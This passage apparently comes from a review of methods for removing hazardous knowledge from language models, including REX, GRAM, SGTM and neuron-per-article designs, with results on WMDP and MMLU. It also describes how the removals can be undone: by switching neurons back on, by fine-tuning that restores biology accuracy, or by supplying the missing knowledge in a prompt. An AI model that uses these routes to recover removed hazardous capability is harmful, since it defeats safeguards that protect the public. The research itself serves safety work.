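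To remove an article, Ghosal and colleagues switch from its set of neurons to that of the most similar article. The resulting model agreed closely with one retrained without the article. Both lost the facts found only in that article and kept those that other articles repeated or made easy to infer. Gradient ascent and NPO damaged related facts at about the same rate as the target.

They also trained a model on web text and the Harry Potter books. With the neurons assigned to the books turned off, it resisted adversarial prompts and relearned held-out passages at about the same rate as a model that had never seen the books. Further training reversed the effect of NPO within ten steps. On four general tests, the design matched a standard model, averaging 56.0% against 55.5%. On Winogrande, one of the four, both models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so that test could hardly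 have shown a loss.

These tests left the removed article's neurons in the model. Anyone who has the weights and knows how titles select neurons could switch the article back on. The developer could permanently set the article's 100 neurons to zero, but other articles use them too. If the selections are random, removing 50 articles this way would erase nearly half the pool.

Keeping shared facts also makes the method better suited to deleting documents than to deleting capabilities. If arithmetic appears in thousands of articles, the shared neurons will learn it, and removing any one article will leave the model's arithmetic intact. Ghosal and colleagues could remove the Harry Potter books as a group because they had defined the group before training.

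### Adding removable parts to a trained model

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials. It tested a method called REX on three mixture-of-experts models that other developers had already trained, including Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters. Each layer of such a model has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

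REX first maps which experts the router favors for hazardous text, by counting how often it picks each expert for hazardous text and subtracting how often it picks the same expert for general text. REX then copies the experts with the largest differences and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text updates only the copies, and general text updates only the original experts, with the copies switched off. Extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous text to the copies. Finally, REX deletes the copies and uses a light round of RMU to suppress what is left.

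In Qwen3.5, deleting the copies lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by 48.4 points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3. When Jin and colleagues trained the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning data, biology accuracy rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX and from 44.1% to 78.3% with RMU alone, close to the original 83.2%.

This difference is much larger than most mapped cuts have produced, but the two methods were tested differently. REX puts the copied experts back for the fine-tuning and deletes them afterwards, so they can absorb hazardous knowledge that the training revives. That suits a developer who wants to improve a model before release. Someone who downloads the public version would train it without the removable experts, and the result does not show how quickly hazardous knowledge would return in that case.

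### What the developer must decide before training

SGTM, GRAM and the design by Ghosal and colleagues all require the developer to name the subject before training. If someone discovers a new danger a year later, no weights are reserved for it, and reserving some would mean training a new model. REX relaxes this requirement but still needs text that represents the danger.

Even with absorption, labels limit which capabilities a developer can assign. Documents about biology or written in Spanish or Lisp are recognisable, but arithmetic appears in recipes, news reports and software, so labelling whole documents would not isolate it. Cloud and colleagues label single tokens, which is more precise, but their labels mostly ignore context, so a number may get the same label whether it is part of a sum or a date. None of these experiments removed a general skill such as arithmetic.

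Reserving weights does not help either when two capabilities depend on the same knowledge, because the developer still has to choose whether a fact useful for making both vaccines and weapons goes into the reserved weights or the shared ones. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one capability may necessarily harm another, and hope only for a better balance. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, warns that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

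Shilov and colleagues also expect SGTM to be as vulnerable as filtering to users who supply the missing knowledge in a prompt.

Most of the evidence for training with reserved weights comes from how well models predict text. The SGTM models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, and the GRAM tests did not measure whether a model could help someone carry out a dangerous task. GRAM's largest model has 5 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model, and training a GRAM model to follow instructions without weakening the separation is still an open problem.
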